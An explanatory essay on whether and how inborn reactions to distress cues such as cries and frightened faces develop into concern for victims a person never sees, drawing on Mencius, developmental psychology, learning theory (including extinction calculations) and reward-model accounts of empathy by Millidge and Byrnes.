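# How innate responses to distress cues become concern for suffering that is never seen

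## The question and the concepts it needs

People seem to need little or no learning to wince at a scream, hurry towards a crying baby or find a frightened face hard to ignore. They also send money to famine victims on another continent, whom they will never see or hear. Psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about how these responses are connected. A *distress cue* is a perceptible sign of suffering, such as a cry, a scream, or a fearful or sad face. An *unseen victim* is someone whose suffering a person knows of only by report, inference or imagination. The question is whether an inborn reaction to distress cues becomes concern for unseen victims and, if so, how.

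### The ox and the sheep

Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE, raised a version of the question with King Xuan of Qi, in a conversation that Eno (2016) translates in *Mencius*. The king had seen an ox on its way to slaughter, where its blood would be used to anoint a newly cast bell. He told his men to spare it because he could not bear to see it whimpering "like an innocent man being taken for execution". When they asked whether to drop the ceremony, he told them to use a sheep instead.

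The king's subjects thought he had swapped an ox for a sheep out of miserliness, and the king himself could not say quite what he had been thinking. Mencius offered him a kinder explanation: "You had seen the ox, but you had not seen the sheep." He added that a gentleman who has heard an animal's voice cannot bear to eat its flesh, and so keeps his distance from the kitchen. Mencius then argued that a man who can lift half a ton can surely lift a feather. In the same way, a king with enough kindness for an ox must have enough for his own people, who were suffering under his wars and taxes, and he needed only to extend it to them.

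At least three things happened in that hall: the king detected distress, it moved him, and he acted. These don't always occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mencius* divides the episode in much the same way, and describes extension as repeating all of it for a new case. The king would have to notice that his subjects suffer as the ox did, feel the same compassion, and change his policies. The entry then raises a question that it traces to the scholar David Nivison, which is why noticing a similarity should produce a motive. The king could grant that his people are as innocent and as frightened as the ox, and still go on taxing them.

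Being moved does not guarantee useful action either. Brys (2023), in *Extending Kindness*, objects to the usual reading of Mencius, on which extending kindness means feeling it towards more people. A ruler might feel for famine victims, move people and grain between districts, and believe that he has been kind, yet leave the victims no better protected. Brys therefore defines extension as the exercise of a capacity for kind action and leaves feeling out of the definition. Whichever reading of Mencius is right, feeling and useful action can occur separately. A taxpayer, for example, can fund foreign aid and feel nothing.

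Acting for someone absent is the hard part, but Mencius's feather comparison assumes that protecting one's subjects is an easier version of what the king had already done in sparing the ox. If the ox's whimper prompted the king to spare it, then kindness towards villagers he cannot hear from the palace is a different task, which he may or may not be capable of.

The story does not show that the whimper alone moved the king, though. Even in front of the ox, he was thinking of an innocent man and an execution, ideas that an animal's noise cannot convey. In Mencius's other famous example, anyone who suddenly sees a child about to fall into a well feels alarm and compassion. In Brys's translation, Mencius expressly denies that the reason is a dislike of the child's cries. The child may not be crying, or even afraid. In that case the onlooker has no distress cue and has to understand what will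 happen next. So responding to a victim in plain view can require some of the same thinking as responding to an unseen one.

### What an inborn detector can pick up

An *innate detector* is a circuit that develops without learning from experience and fires in response to a simple sensory pattern. "Innate" here means only "unlearned", as it does in Carruthers's *Innateness in Mind*, so an innate response can still change. For example, mammals find bitter tastes repulsive from the start, but many adults enjoy them.

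The best-studied example of an innate response is the response to faces, whether distressed or not. Human newborns prefer to look at three dark blobs arranged like eyes and a mouth, with two on top and one below. Researchers have reported this preference within minutes of birth, and adults still see faces in clouds and on the Moon. In *Face detection mechanisms*, Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024) review the newborn studies along with their own work on newly hatched chicks. Chicks that have never seen a face show the same preference, and Kobylkov and Vallortigara recorded neurons in such chicks that responded strongly to the three-blob pattern and much less to inverted or lopsided versions of it.

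Some neuroscientists doubt that anything so specific is inborn. They think that the central part of the visual field happens to suit the curves and sizes of faces, and that experience accounts for the rest. In support of this, monkeys raised without seeing faces do not develop the usual face areas in the cortex. Kobylkov and Vallortigara reply that the detector may be below the cortex, and that no single low-level property, such as having more elements in the upper half, explains what newborns and chicks prefer. The chick recordings make a good case for their view in chicks, but the matter is less settled for human babies, because nobody can record single neurons in them.

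Screams have a still simpler pattern called roughness, a rapid fluctuation in loudness between 30 and 150 times a second. Arnal and Gonçalves (2025), in *Rough is salient*, find that roughness is strong in screams and weak in ordinary speech and song. When listeners rated trains of clicks at different rates, their dislike peaked at about 40 clicks a second. Sirens, fire alarms and the scratchy violins in frightening films are also rough. Arnal and Gonçalves infer that evolution shaped screams to exploit an old alarm pathway in the listener's brain. That is plausible, but listeners old enough to rate sounds on a five-point scale have also had years to learn what screams mean.

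An innate detector for distress cues cannot tell a fire alarm from suffering. The usual explanation for why evolution would produce such a detector depends on the *world model*, the learned concepts and expectations with which a brain or machine represents its surroundings. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes (2026) argues that the brain builds this model during a lifetime, starting from random connections. An adult's idea of suffering then consists of unlabeled entries of the form "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". Genes can direct the growth of a circuit that takes its input from the eye or ear, because those signals arrive in predictable places, but not one that reads off "someone is suffering", because that idea does not exist when the circuit forms and nothing fixes in advance where or in what code it will end up.

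An innate detector can still use a crude sensory heuristic. Byrnes's example is a spider detector in the brainstem that responds to little more than blobs and a skittering motion. It will fire at centipedes and harmless spiders, and it will miss a venomous spider that looks odd and sits still. A distress detector of this kind would respond to an actor's scream, but not to a patient lying quietly in agony or to King Xuan's sheep, which the king had not seen.

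The argument depends on the disputed premise that the cortex starts out more or less blank. Carruthers defends a much richer inborn endowment, with specialised learning systems for number, the geometry of a room and recognising agents. Yet even the agent system, as Carruthers describes it, relies on simple signs: eyes or eye-like shapes, self-started movement and movement towards a goal. A richer endowment would improve the heuristics but would not obviously supply a ready-made concept of suffering.

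*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives another reason why evolution would tolerate false alarms. When an animal loses little by responding but failing to respond can be catastrophic, the best possible alarm will often go off when nothing is wrong. Let *C* be what the animal loses by responding and *L* the loss that a response would prevent. The animal does best to respond whenever the probability of a real emergency is greater than *C*/*L*. If *L* is a hundred times *C*, it should respond to any sign with more than a 1% chance of being genuine, and its responses to signs near that threshold will be false alarms about 99 times in 100. Nesse is writing about the body's own defences, such as pain, vomiting and anxiety, but the arithmetic should also hold for a parent responding to a crying infant.

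Some false alarms have serious consequences. Large eyes and a small nose prompt adults to care, presumably because babies have these features, but some grown men have them too. *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, describes an analysis by Johnson and King of 1,200 men convicted of felonies around Minneapolis in 2009. Baby-faced men were less likely to go to prison, even after the researchers controlled for other features of their cases.

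### From a reflex to a want

A detector by itself produces immediate reactions, such as a start, a racing heart or a turn of the head. To shape what someone wants later, it has to feed into learning. It does this through *reward*, an internal signal, positive or negative, that trains what an agent wants and avoids. Unlike in everyday English, a reward in this sense can be unpleasant, so pain counts as a negative reward. Some things, such as sweet tastes and painful sensations, are rewarding or punishing from birth. Others become so by association. In Carruthers's example, children who eat broccoli dipped in sugar or peanut butter come to like it plain.

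*Generalization* occurs when a response that someone acquired in one situation appears in another that resembles it. The situations can be similar in meaning without looking alike. Byrnes notes that a person gets nervous on hearing that there is a spider behind them, even without seeing it. The words look and sound nothing like a spider, but they bring the concept to mind, and the nervousness comes with it. News of a famine might produce a response in a similar way, but it may not, because the famine, unlike the spider, is far away and endangers other people.

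Designers of *brain-like AGI*, a hypothetical general AI that would learn and form motives using algorithms similar to the brain's, face the same problem. Such a machine would build its own unlabelled concepts, so nobody could simply point to the one for "person" and attach concern to it. Byrnes studies human social instincts in the hope that an account of how people come to care about each other's welfare would help engineers build machines that care about it too.

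### Catching a feeling, caring, and understanding

In everyday speech, "empathy" covers several reactions with different functions. *Emotional contagion* is coming to feel what another feels, without necessarily caring about them. *Empathic concern* is a motive to improve another's condition for that person's sake. *Perspective taking* is working out what someone else feels, believes or wants. The handbook chapter treats them as separate but interacting components of empathy that depend on partly separate brain systems.

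Contagion alone is a poor basis for helping. Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt (2014), in *The emergence of human prosociality*, describe a monkey that sees a snake and gives an alarm call, which arouses the rest of the group, and they all move off. The spread of fear is useful, but it doesn't require any monkey to care about another. Similarly, a person who only catches someone else's distress can relieve their own by leaving the room. King Xuan could have avoided seeing the ox by having it taken round by another gate. Sparing it suggests some concern for the ox, but a wish for relief from an unpleasant sight would explain his order nearly as well, and the case for concern is weaker because he had a sheep sacrificed in its place.

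Understanding how someone feels doesn't guarantee kindness. Jensen and colleagues mention sadists, who understand very well how their victims feel and enjoy it. But an unseen victim provides no distress cues to respond to, so a person must first form some representation of the victim's situation. Researchers disagree about where the motive for kindness then comes from.

### Three candidate answers

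One answer is that learning extends the inborn response. When a child hears cries and sees frightened faces, an innate detector fires, and the child's brain learns to link the reaction with what the child is thinking at the time, such as that someone has been hurt, is hungry, or has lost a parent. Later the thought alone triggers the reaction. The psychologists Martin Hoffman and James Blair have proposed versions of this, and Byrnes has proposed a circuit that might carry it out. The answer is attractive because it needs only a crude detector and ordinary learning. Its weak point is *extinction*, in which a learned response weakens when its cue is no longer followed by the original trigger. A donor can read about distant famines for forty years without hearing a scream, so the answer has to explain why the donor's concern doesn't fade.

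The rival answer accepts that the king's response was *cue-bound*, meaning that it occurred only when its original sensory trigger was present. If such responses are normally cue-bound, concern for unseen victims must come from something else, most obviously social norms and reasoning. Jensen and colleagues treat norms as a separate factor, alongside concern and empathy, in explaining why humans help one another. They suggest that some children may help because adults have taught them to, much as adults teach them to eat with a fork. In ancient China, the later Confucian Xunzi leaned towards this answer. He emphasised studying the classics and performing the rituals, while Mencius trusted more to reflection on inborn feeling. The rival answer has to explain why people who help strangers far away so often report being moved.

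Concern for others may also arise without a detector. Each person learns from experience that pain, cold and hunger are bad, and uses the same concepts to think about other people's pain, cold and hunger. Some of the badness could then spill over from one's own case to theirs because the brain represents the two in similar ways. This would happen without effort, unlike deliberately imagining oneself in another's shoes. *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) contrasts that deliberate exercise with Mencius's method of starting from the concern one already has for people nearby. However, people also tell themselves and others apart very well, so if their brains learn accurately, they might be expected to learn that they don't feel a stranger's toothache.

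The answers make different predictions. If learning extends a cue-triggered response, people who lack the detector, or who grew up cut off from the cues, should care less about victims they only read about. If the response still requires the cues, a written report should stir little feeling, and whether people help victims they can't see should depend on what their community teaches. If concern spills over from one's own feelings, it should depend on having had those feelings, so someone who has never felt pain should find it hard to mind another person's. These processes may also combine, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. A woman who gives to famine relief every December may have acquired her concern at the age of three from hearing her brother cry, and may keep giving because her church expects it.

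## Psychological theories of how distress cues come to stand for absent victims

If the woman who gives to famine relief every December got her concern from hearing her brother cry, something connected his crying with strangers she would never hear. Two psychologists have described how learning might make this connection. Martin Hoffman, at New York University, wanted to know why bystanders help. James Blair, at the US National Institute of Mental Health, wanted to know why most people avoid hurting each other and psychopaths often don't. Partly because of this difference, Hoffman's theory is more useful for explaining concern for unseen victims.

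### Hoffman's routes to another person's distress

The basic case in Hoffman's *Empathy, Its Arousal, and Prosocial Functioning* (2000) is a bystander who witnesses someone in pain or danger. The bystander may not want to help, or may want to for selfish reasons or out of real concern. According to Hoffman, bystanders are moved by empathic distress, an unpleasant feeling in response to someone else's trouble. He thinks several different processes, which he calls modes, can produce this feeling.

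The simplest mode appears soon after birth, when babies cry on hearing another baby cry. Hoffman counted this reactive crying as a mode in his earlier papers, but as the first stage of development in his book, published in French as *Empathie et développement moral*. In mimicry, another mode, people automatically copy the faces and postures of those they are watching, and feedback from their own muscles gives them a little of the same feeling. Conditioning takes longer. When an anxious mother holds her baby stiffly, the baby gets upset while seeing her strained face and hearing her strained voice. After enough repetitions, her face alone upsets the baby, and other people's strained faces may too.

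In direct association, the victim's situation reminds the onlooker of something painful in their own past. A boy who once cut his finger sees blood on another child's hand and winces, even if he has never seen anyone else cry over a cut. Vaish and Warneken (2011), in *Social-Cognitive Contributors to Young Children's Empathic and Prosocial Behavior*, explain that Hoffman regards mimicry, conditioning and direct association as involuntary and requiring little thought. None of these modes requires language. They matter most in early childhood but continue throughout life, especially face to face.

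Empathy for an unseen victim requires the two more advanced modes, association through language and role-taking. Someone reading a letter from a friend whose son has died can't hear the friend crying. The reader has to understand the words and connect them with their own experiences, or with an image of the friend's face, before feeling anything. Hoffman accepted that this work puts some distance between the reader and the victim. In role-taking, people imagine how they would feel in the victim's place, or how the victim feels. Hoffman thought that the first usually arouses more feeling but can lead to what he called egoistic drift, in which a person starts by thinking about the victim and ends up absorbed in their own memories or discomfort.

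Little of Hoffman's theory requires an innate detector for distress cues. Reactive crying and mimicry look like inborn reactions to another's distress. But a baby with an anxious mother learns to associate her face, the distress cue, with its own discomfort. Direct association also draws on the child's own pain. Hoffman's theory therefore describes both how an inborn response extends to other people and how the badness of a person's own experiences carries over to theirs.

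### From crying along to caring about a life

Hoffman's stages follow the child's growing understanding of other people. Newborns cry when they hear another baby cry. Around their first birthday, children respond to someone else's distress as if it were their own. In one of Hoffman's examples, a girl saw another child fall and cry, then put her thumb in her mouth and buried her head in her mother's lap. A little later, toddlers know that the other child is the one in trouble but assume that the child needs what they would need, so a toddler may lead a crying friend to his own mother even though the friend's mother is in the room.

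In the second half of their second year, children begin to understand that other people have their own inner states. Hoffman calls their empathy from then on "veridical", meaning that it fits what the other person feels. He describes a small boy who brought his own teddy bear to a crying friend and, when that failed, went to the next room for something of the friend's.

In the last stage, older children understand that other people have a past and a future, and can feel distress at someone's life condition whatever that person's face shows. An adult may feel very sad watching a terminally ill child who doesn't know the diagnosis and is playing happily, even though every cue in the room suggests that the child is fine. With further development, people can feel similar distress for whole groups, such as refugees or the poor. If Hoffman is right, concern for unseen victims needs no new motive,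 because the same distress becomes attached to a fuller understanding of other people's lives.

Hoffman also holds that as children come to distinguish themselves from others, some of their empathic distress turns into compassion for the victim, or empathic concern. This is the least explained step in the theory, since a child who discovers that the pain belongs to someone else might just as well be relieved. Bullinger, Christner and colleagues (2026), in *Individual differences in empathy‐related responses in early childhood*, looked for this step in 362 German and Canadian children aged three to six. Each child watched an experimenter pretend to hurt a finger with a clipboard. The researchers labelled the four groups they found prosocial, empathic, self-distressed and uninvolved. The groups did not differ in how well they understood other people's beliefs and desires. This counts against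 the view that such understanding turns distress into concern, although the children were all past the age at which Hoffman expects the change to begin.

Hoffman named two biases in people's concern for others, one toward victims who are familiar or similar to the observer and one toward victims who are suffering here and now. *Hillary has a point* (2015), a short essay by Hoffman and the psychologist John Gibbs published by Oxford University Press, gives the example of a nation that follows the story of a baby trapped in a well while it barely notices attempted genocide in Rwanda or Darfur. Gibbs and Hoffman see some benefit in the biases, because a society whose members always empathized with everyone and tried to help them might quickly come to a halt.

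Hoffman's theory can explain why people empathize more with victims who are present and with people like themselves. A crying child in the same room can engage every mode of empathic arousal, while a distant one can engage only language and role-taking. People's memories also fit the troubles of others like them better than the troubles of strangers. But having so many modes makes the theory hard to test, because it can attribute a reader's distress at a famine report to the language mode and a lack of distress to bias. Testing it would require knowing how strong each mode is, and Hoffman gives no numbers.

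### Blair and the aversion to doing harm

Blair's first theory, published in 1995, drew on reports by ethologists that in many species the loser of a fight can stop the attack with a display of submission, as when a dog bares its throat. Blair proposed that people have a similar *violence inhibition mechanism*. A sad face or the sound of crying sets it off, and an attacker tends to withdraw. Learning then extends the mechanism to thoughts. When a child hits another child, who cries, the mechanism is set off while the first child still has the blow in mind. After enough of these episodes, the thought of hitting sets it off, and the child holds back before anyone has cried. Blair suggested that thoughts about a victim's state, such as that she must be cold and hungry, could also come to set it off.

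In *Applying a cognitive neuroscience perspective to the disorder of psychopathy*, Blair (2005) moved to a broader account, the integrated emotion systems model. *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy* (Blair, 2007) describes the learning in terms that would fit any other punishment. The victim's fear or sadness is now an *aversive reinforcer*, an unpleasant event that teaches people to avoid whatever led to it. The temporal cortex represents the harmful act, and the amygdala, deep in the temporal lobe, links this representation with the victim's distress. When the person next considers the act, the amygdala signals the expected distress to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, which represents the outcome as bad. Other systems then use this information to select an action.

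The best evidence for the theory comes from how children judge hitting and breaches of convention, such as breaking a dress code. From about 39 months, they are less likely to say that hitting would be fine if no rule forbade it. Blair thinks this is because hitting makes people cry whether or not there is a rule, while breaking a dress code doesn't. Autistic children with marked problems in planning and self-control still make the distinction, which counts against a rival theory that children work it out by abstract reasoning. Psychopaths, who react weakly to others' distress, make it less clearly.

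The theory does explain concern for some unseen victims. A factory manager may refuse to dump solvent in a river because the thought of poisoning people horrifies him, even though he will never meet the villagers downstream. This learned aversion can stop him only if he understands that dumping harms people.

Blair's theory can't explain why someone donates to famine relief without additions. The donor didn't cause the famine, so there is no act for her to avoid, and throwing away the charity's letter doesn't hurt anyone in the way that hitting does. If the theory added that stopping an unpleasant event is rewarding, it would explain how a girl who pats her brother until he goes quiet learns to comfort people. But she could also end her discomfort by leaving the room, and a donor could end hers faster by turning the page than by writing a cheque. Blair's aversion could apply to someone who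 regards failing to give as a kind of harm, but that person has already made a moral judgment about omissions, which the theory doesn't explain.

### The extinction problem

Learned responses can fade, and this matters more for concern about famine than for aversion to hitting. The standard way of calculating how fast they fade comes from the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, who published their rule in 1972. Each time a cue appears, the strength of the response to it changes by

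Δ*V* = *αβ*(*λ* − *V*)

Here *V* is the current strength of the response, *α* is how noticeable the cue is, and *β* is a learning rate that depends on the outcome. *λ* is the greatest strength the outcome can support, which can be 1 when a cry follows and 0 when none does. If several cues appear together, the *V* in the brackets is the sum of their strengths. The expression in brackets is a *prediction error*, the difference between what happened and what the learner expected. Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015), in *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior*, describe the same kind of updating in models of habit, where a fraction of the prediction error is added to the previous estimate.

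Suppose that *αβ* is 0.1, and that at first a small girl feels nothing at the thought that someone is hurt. Her brother hurts himself and cries, and the strength of her response to the thought rises to 0.1. He does it again, and it rises by a tenth of the remaining 0.9, to 0.19. After twenty such occasions it has reached 0.88. She then grows up, moves away, and reads one report of distant suffering a month, with no cry after any of them. Now *λ* is 0, and each report removes a tenth of what is left, so that after *n* reports

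*V* = 0.88 × 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>

Her response has a strength of 0.25 after one year, 0.07 after two, and less than 0.002 after five. Even if she unlearned it ten times as slowly, it would fall below 0.01 within forty years.

Gęsiarz and Crockett describe classical conditioning as a way of extending inborn reactions to new signals that predict the original trigger in an animal's current environment. A newspaper report of a famine doesn't predict that the reader will hear a cry, so it would make sense for a famine donor to learn to stop responding to such reports. Each time she reads one and hears no cry, she has another chance to learn this. Aversion to hitting is partly protected from this kind of unlearning, because people who never hit anyone never get to observe a blow without a cry.

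### How the response might survive

Words might acquire emotional force from other words. In *second-order conditioning*, a cue that already produces a response trains a new cue, without the original trigger. The girl learns "hurt" from her brother's cries and later learns "famine" from sentences about people being hurt. The basic Rescorla–Wagner rule can't produce this, since only the original trigger raises *λ* above 0, but animals do learn this way and later rules allow for it. Rizley and Rescorla found in 1972 that rats could still fear a second-order cue after the experimenters had extinguished the cue that trained it. Second-order conditioning therefore helps explain how the response spreads to so many topics, and why it might persist after the cue that trained it loses its effect. It doesn't explain how the response recovers its strength, because the response to "famine" should also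 fade if people keep hearing the word and nothing unpleasant follows.

Adults hear children cry, visit hospitals and go to funerals, and each occasion should strengthen the link between the thought of suffering and the inborn reaction. The strength of the link depends on how often this happens. If one in twenty of a person's thoughts about suffering comes with a cry, and the link strengthens and weakens at the same rate, its average strength will settle at one twentieth of the maximum. On this simple version of the theory, parents of young children should respond more to distant famines than their childless friends do, other things being equal.

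A more serious difficulty is that people can tell a newspaper from a crying child. The Rescorla–Wagner rule adds up the strengths of all the cues present, so it can assign them different values. Suppose that a woman has the thought "someone is suffering" in two situations. When the victim is in front of her, a cry always follows, and when she is reading a newspaper, it never does. If the thought, the victim's presence and the newspaper all start at zero and she learns about them equally fast, their strengths end up at +1/3, +2/3 and −1/3. She responds at full strength to the victim in front of her (1/3 + 2/3 = 1) and not at all to the report (1/3 − 1/3 = 0). More crying children won't change this, because she has learned that no cry follows when she is reading a newspaper. Ordinary learning has made her concern cue-bound. Byrnes has proposed gated learning, in which the brain learns in some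 situations and not in others, which might prevent this.

Real animals don't always follow this rule. Extinguished responses often return after a rest or in a new place, which suggests that extinction suppresses the old learning without erasing it. Gęsiarz and Crockett also describe a procedure in which an animal learns to approach a signal that comes with food, and then gets the food only when it holds back. Animals have kept approaching for thousands of trials, even though they lose food by doing so. Whenever they do hold back, though, the signal comes with food again, so their persistence may depend on this occasional pairing, which a newspaper reader lacks.

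Imagining a victim might sustain the learned response when there is no real cry to reinforce it. If a reader vividly pictures a starving child, and the picture produces 30% of the reaction that a real child would, then *λ* is 0.3 and the response settles there instead of at zero. Persson and Savulescu (2017) offer some support for this in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, where they argue that an imagined pain resembles a felt one closely enough to motivate action, though less strongly. But imagery can sustain the response only if it can trigger the innate reaction, and an innate detector that takes its input from the eye or ear may not respond to a mental picture at all. The picture would then be another learned cue, and the response to it would fade too.

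A person might also keep helping after the feeling has gone. Persson and Savulescu give the example of someone who grabs a pedestrian about to step in front of a bus, with no time to empathize. They suggest that the rescuer has a habit, and a standing motive, left over from empathizing with people in similar danger. Habits can be persistent. Gęsiarz and Crockett describe rats that learned to press a lever for sweetened water. Experimenters then made the water repulsive by pairing it with a chemical that causes nausea. Rats with little training stopped pressing, but rats with extensive training carried on, although they no longer wanted the water. A monthly bank transfer to a famine charity could work like this. But habit would not explain why the donor is still moved by what she reads, if she is.

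### Reasoning and norms

Perhaps the original response does fade and something else takes over. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer proposes that reasoning can extend concern to others, and his argument doesn't involve distress cues. He argues that evolution left people with concern for relatives and for those who return favours. But people who live together also have to defend their conduct to one another, and "because it's good for me" convinces nobody else. They need reasons that others could accept, which must apply to anyone in the same position. A man who admits that his interests don't matter more than his neighbour's just because they are his will struggle to say why his village matters more than the next one. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because it may take people further than they meant to go.

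Nivison's question about King Xuan applies here too, because the man might agree that the next village matters just as much and still do nothing for it. Singer answers, in part, that people dislike finding themselves inconsistent, which is true, but they also tolerate a great deal of inconsistency.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz gives emotion a larger role in *Against Empathy* (2011). He thinks moral judgments consist of feelings such as anger, guilt and admiration, which are mostly about kinds of action. People despise an act as soon as they classify it as theft, torture or genocide, without needing to think about how any victim feels. They can even condemn tax evasion, whose victims are almost impossible to picture. Prinz argues that this is why anger at injustice can extend to distant victims when empathy can't. Empathy, which he defines as feeling what one takes another person to feel,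 works between two people and favours those who are close or similar.

The psychologist Paul Bloom makes a similar case in a book with the same title, *Against Empathy* (2016), and he also uses "empathy" to mean the kind in which "your suffering makes me suffer". In an extract published by TED, he admits that he often thinks about the Newtown school shooting and hardly ever about the murdered children of Chicago. He is a white professor and father from Connecticut, and the Newtown families resemble people he loves. Newtown received so much charity that it became a burden. Bloom would prefer people to rely on reasoning and a more diffuse compassion. Persson and Savulescu report that he finds it odd to speak of having empathy for millions of malaria victims but normal to speak of being concerned about them.

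Prinz's explanation of how children learn that harming people is bad competes with Blair's. A child who hurts someone gets a smack, a scolding or an hour alone in her room. She feels fear, sadness or shame, and worries about losing her parents' love. She also sees that the adults are outraged, and imitates their outrage when other children do the same thing. By then she may no longer be thinking about the victim. Prinz argues that psychopaths are a poor test between the two theories because they lack fear and sadness as well as empathy, so punishment doesn't teach them much either.

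Blair answers that adults also punish children for breaking conventions, yet children distinguish conventions from harm. This is a good objection to a theory based on punishment alone, but it isn't decisive, because children could learn the difference from what caregivers say. Blair himself notes that caregivers talk about the victim when a child hurts someone, and about the rules when a child breaks a convention. But an explanation like "look, you made him cry" also directs the child's attention to a distress cue. Hoffman called this kind of discipline induction and thought it was the main way parents turn empathy into guilt. In an ordinary home, children hear the cry and the explanation together, so it is hard to tell which one they learn from.

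Norms can more easily explain why concern for absent victims doesn't undergo extinction. Prinz says that people are conditioned to despise certain acts, so the emotions he describes could in principle fade too. But other people often react to a famine report, even though no victim's cry follows it. Friends look dismayed, a preacher asks for money, and a colleague mentions that she has given some. A community can go on reinforcing its members' responses to victims none of them has met. It can also stop, or reinforce other responses instead. Persson and Savulescu point out that adults can just as easily teach children to be outraged by people who work on Sundays.

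They also raise a case that Prinz's theory handles badly. Earthquakes and congenital disabilities involve no wrongdoer, so anger and guilt have no proper object, yet people still want to help. Prinz can reply that he doesn't object to *concern*, a negative feeling about someone's need that doesn't have to match what that person feels. For example, an observer may worry about a drug addict who is enjoying a hit. Prinz thinks that concern depends less than empathy does on closeness and similarity, and that people can feel it for groups. This brings his view closer to Hoffman's, in which the last stage involves much the same feeling. But Prinz doesn't say how concern develops, so an inborn response to distress might still be its source.

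### Imagination under the guidance of reflection

Persson and Savulescu agree with Bloom that understanding someone's pain isn't enough to make a person care, but they find no explanation in his book of what does make people care if empathy doesn't. They add that the compassion he prefers has the same faults as empathy, because people feel more of it for one identifiable victim than for a crowd. They propose that people can direct empathy, since they take it to be imagining another's feeling, and people can imagine things on purpose.

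Persson and Savulescu's simplest example involves only one person. Someone who learns that they will be in severe pain this evening imagines it at once and looks desperately for a way out. They hardly react to the same pain if it is a year away. But they can reason that it will one day be just as real and make an effort to picture it, which makes them more inclined to prevent it. Persson and Savulescu think the same effort works for strangers. For a large group, a person can imagine the suffering of one arbitrary member and then remind themselves that every other member's suffering is just as real. Persson and Savulescu expect this to correct the biases only in part.

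Gibbs and Hoffman similarly recommend imagining a stranger as a member of one's own family. They mention a man who chased and caught someone who had pushed an elderly woman onto subway tracks. He explained that she could have been his mother. But too much imagination can backfire. Students in a high school course on humanitarian problems ended it less motivated to act, apparently because the scale of the suffering overwhelmed them. Gibbs and Hoffman therefore want empathy combined with principles of justice, which depend less on how strong a victim's distress cues are. Peterson (2017) also defends empathy against Bloom and Prinz, as a virtue with an important but complicated role in moral life.

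These replies reduce the disagreement considerably. Bloom and Prinz object mainly to letting empathy decide whom to help. Persson and Savulescu accept that the best policies may come from people who have set empathy aside, but doubt that anyone would carry out those policies without it. The two sides still disagree about why a person would imagine a distant stranger's suffering at all. Persson and Savulescu answer that people already empathize a little without trying, and that this faint concern, together with reason, is enough to make them start imagining it. If extinction has removed even the faint concern, then reasoning or a norm has to prompt them without it.

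## The claim that concern for others arises without any special detector

Concern for others may have a simpler source than an inborn response to cries. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Beren Millidge, a neuroscientist and AI researcher, argues that any brain organised like a mammal's will begin to mind others' pain simply because it has learned to mind its own. He thinks the basic ability arose as a by-product of this learning and that evolution then adjusted it, whereas many researchers assume that empathy evolved as a special ability because animals that helped each other got help in return.

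### From "I am in pain" to "she is in pain"

Like Byrnes, Millidge thinks that the brain learns its world model from scratch. The state of this model at any moment is a pattern of activity across a huge number of neurons. Reward is far simpler, perhaps a single number. The brain has to work out the reward for each state, and it can't do so by trying everything, because many of the situations it must evaluate have never happened. Someone deciding whether to climb onto a wet roof has to judge how bad a fall would be without ever having had one. So the brain learns a *reward model*, a function that estimates the reward for a given state of the world model. It learns this function from the states and rewards that the person has experienced, and estimates the reward for new states by their similarity to those.

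The thoughts "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" are similar because both use the concept of pain. Suppose the first thought consists of two features, *pain* and *me*, and the second of *pain* and *her*. As in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, each feature has a weight, and the weights add up to a predicted reward. To use invented numbers, let a child's own pain bring a reward of −1. If all the weights start at zero and the child has learned only from her own pain, *pain* and *me* end up at −0.5 each. The first time she thinks "she is in pain", *pain* contributes −0.5 and *her* contributes nothing, so the child finds another girl's pain half as bad as her own, although all her rewards so far have been selfish.

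A brain could avoid this by keeping separate concepts for itself and for others, but Millidge points out that doing so would require at least twice the storage and twice the experience. He explains mirror neurons in the same way. These cells fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another animal perform it, as one would expect if they represent the action regardless of who performs it.

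Millidge thinks the brain makes this mistake in two places. One system learns which plans are worth pursuing, and its mistake produces a motive to help. Another, centred on the amygdala, learns to predict bodily reactions such as flinching, and its mistake makes people wince at someone else's injury. He treats understanding other people as separate from caring about them. An ideal planner that could look up the exact value of every outcome would not need a reward model, and might understand people perfectly without caring about them at all.

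The argument applies well to unseen victims. A reward model is useful because it can evaluate situations that a person is only imagining, and this doesn't require a face or voice. A famine report, for example, makes readers think of hunger, which they have felt themselves.

### What the theory predicts

If Millidge is right, people should feel more for those who resemble them, and their empathy should weaken gradually as resemblance decreases, with no sharp cutoff. He reports that people's empathy for other species declines with evolutionary distance. Empathy should also be common among mammals and birds, because they share a basic architecture, and he cites rats that give up food when getting it would shock another rat. Finally, psychopaths should have trouble learning from reward and punishment in general, and he thinks they do.

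These predictions fit the facts fairly well, but most would also fit a theory based on an innate detector. A detector tuned to human faces would respond more to a chimpanzee than to a fish, and evolution could have given every mammal a detector for its own species. Another of Millidge's predictions is hard to disprove, because he expects more capable brains to have wider empathy but adds that they may also draw finer distinctions.

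To explain cruelty, Millidge needs something that suppresses the empathic response. He cites a brain-recording study of Israeli Jewish and Palestinian Arab adolescents, who at first responded empathically to both groups. Their response to the other group then fell, while their response to their own group rose. Evolution can't specify in advance who the enemy will be, so Millidge infers that the cortex learns this, and that a second learned model adjusts the reward model's output to the context. He suggests that this is why mass murder usually requires a long period of dehumanization beforehand.

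The theory holds that a brain can learn to treat an enemy's pain differently from a friend's. This creates a difficulty for the rest of the theory, because such a brain should also be able to learn to treat everyone else's pain differently from its own.

### Tofu and feta

Steven Byrnes thinks that the reward model would very quickly learn to distinguish a person's own experiences from other people's. In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), he compares tofu with feta. They look alike, and people can eat both with a fork, but liking tofu doesn't make an adult like feta. The world model has to distinguish them to predict how they taste, and the reward model can then value them separately. Byrnes eating tofu and his friend Ahmed eating tofu are also similar situations, but Byrnes should chew and will end up full only when he is the one eating. When Ahmed eats, Byrnes tastes nothing and stays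 hungry. Adults of sound mind don't confuse the two situations, and whenever Ahmed eats and Byrnes gets no reward, Byrnes's reward model can correct itself.

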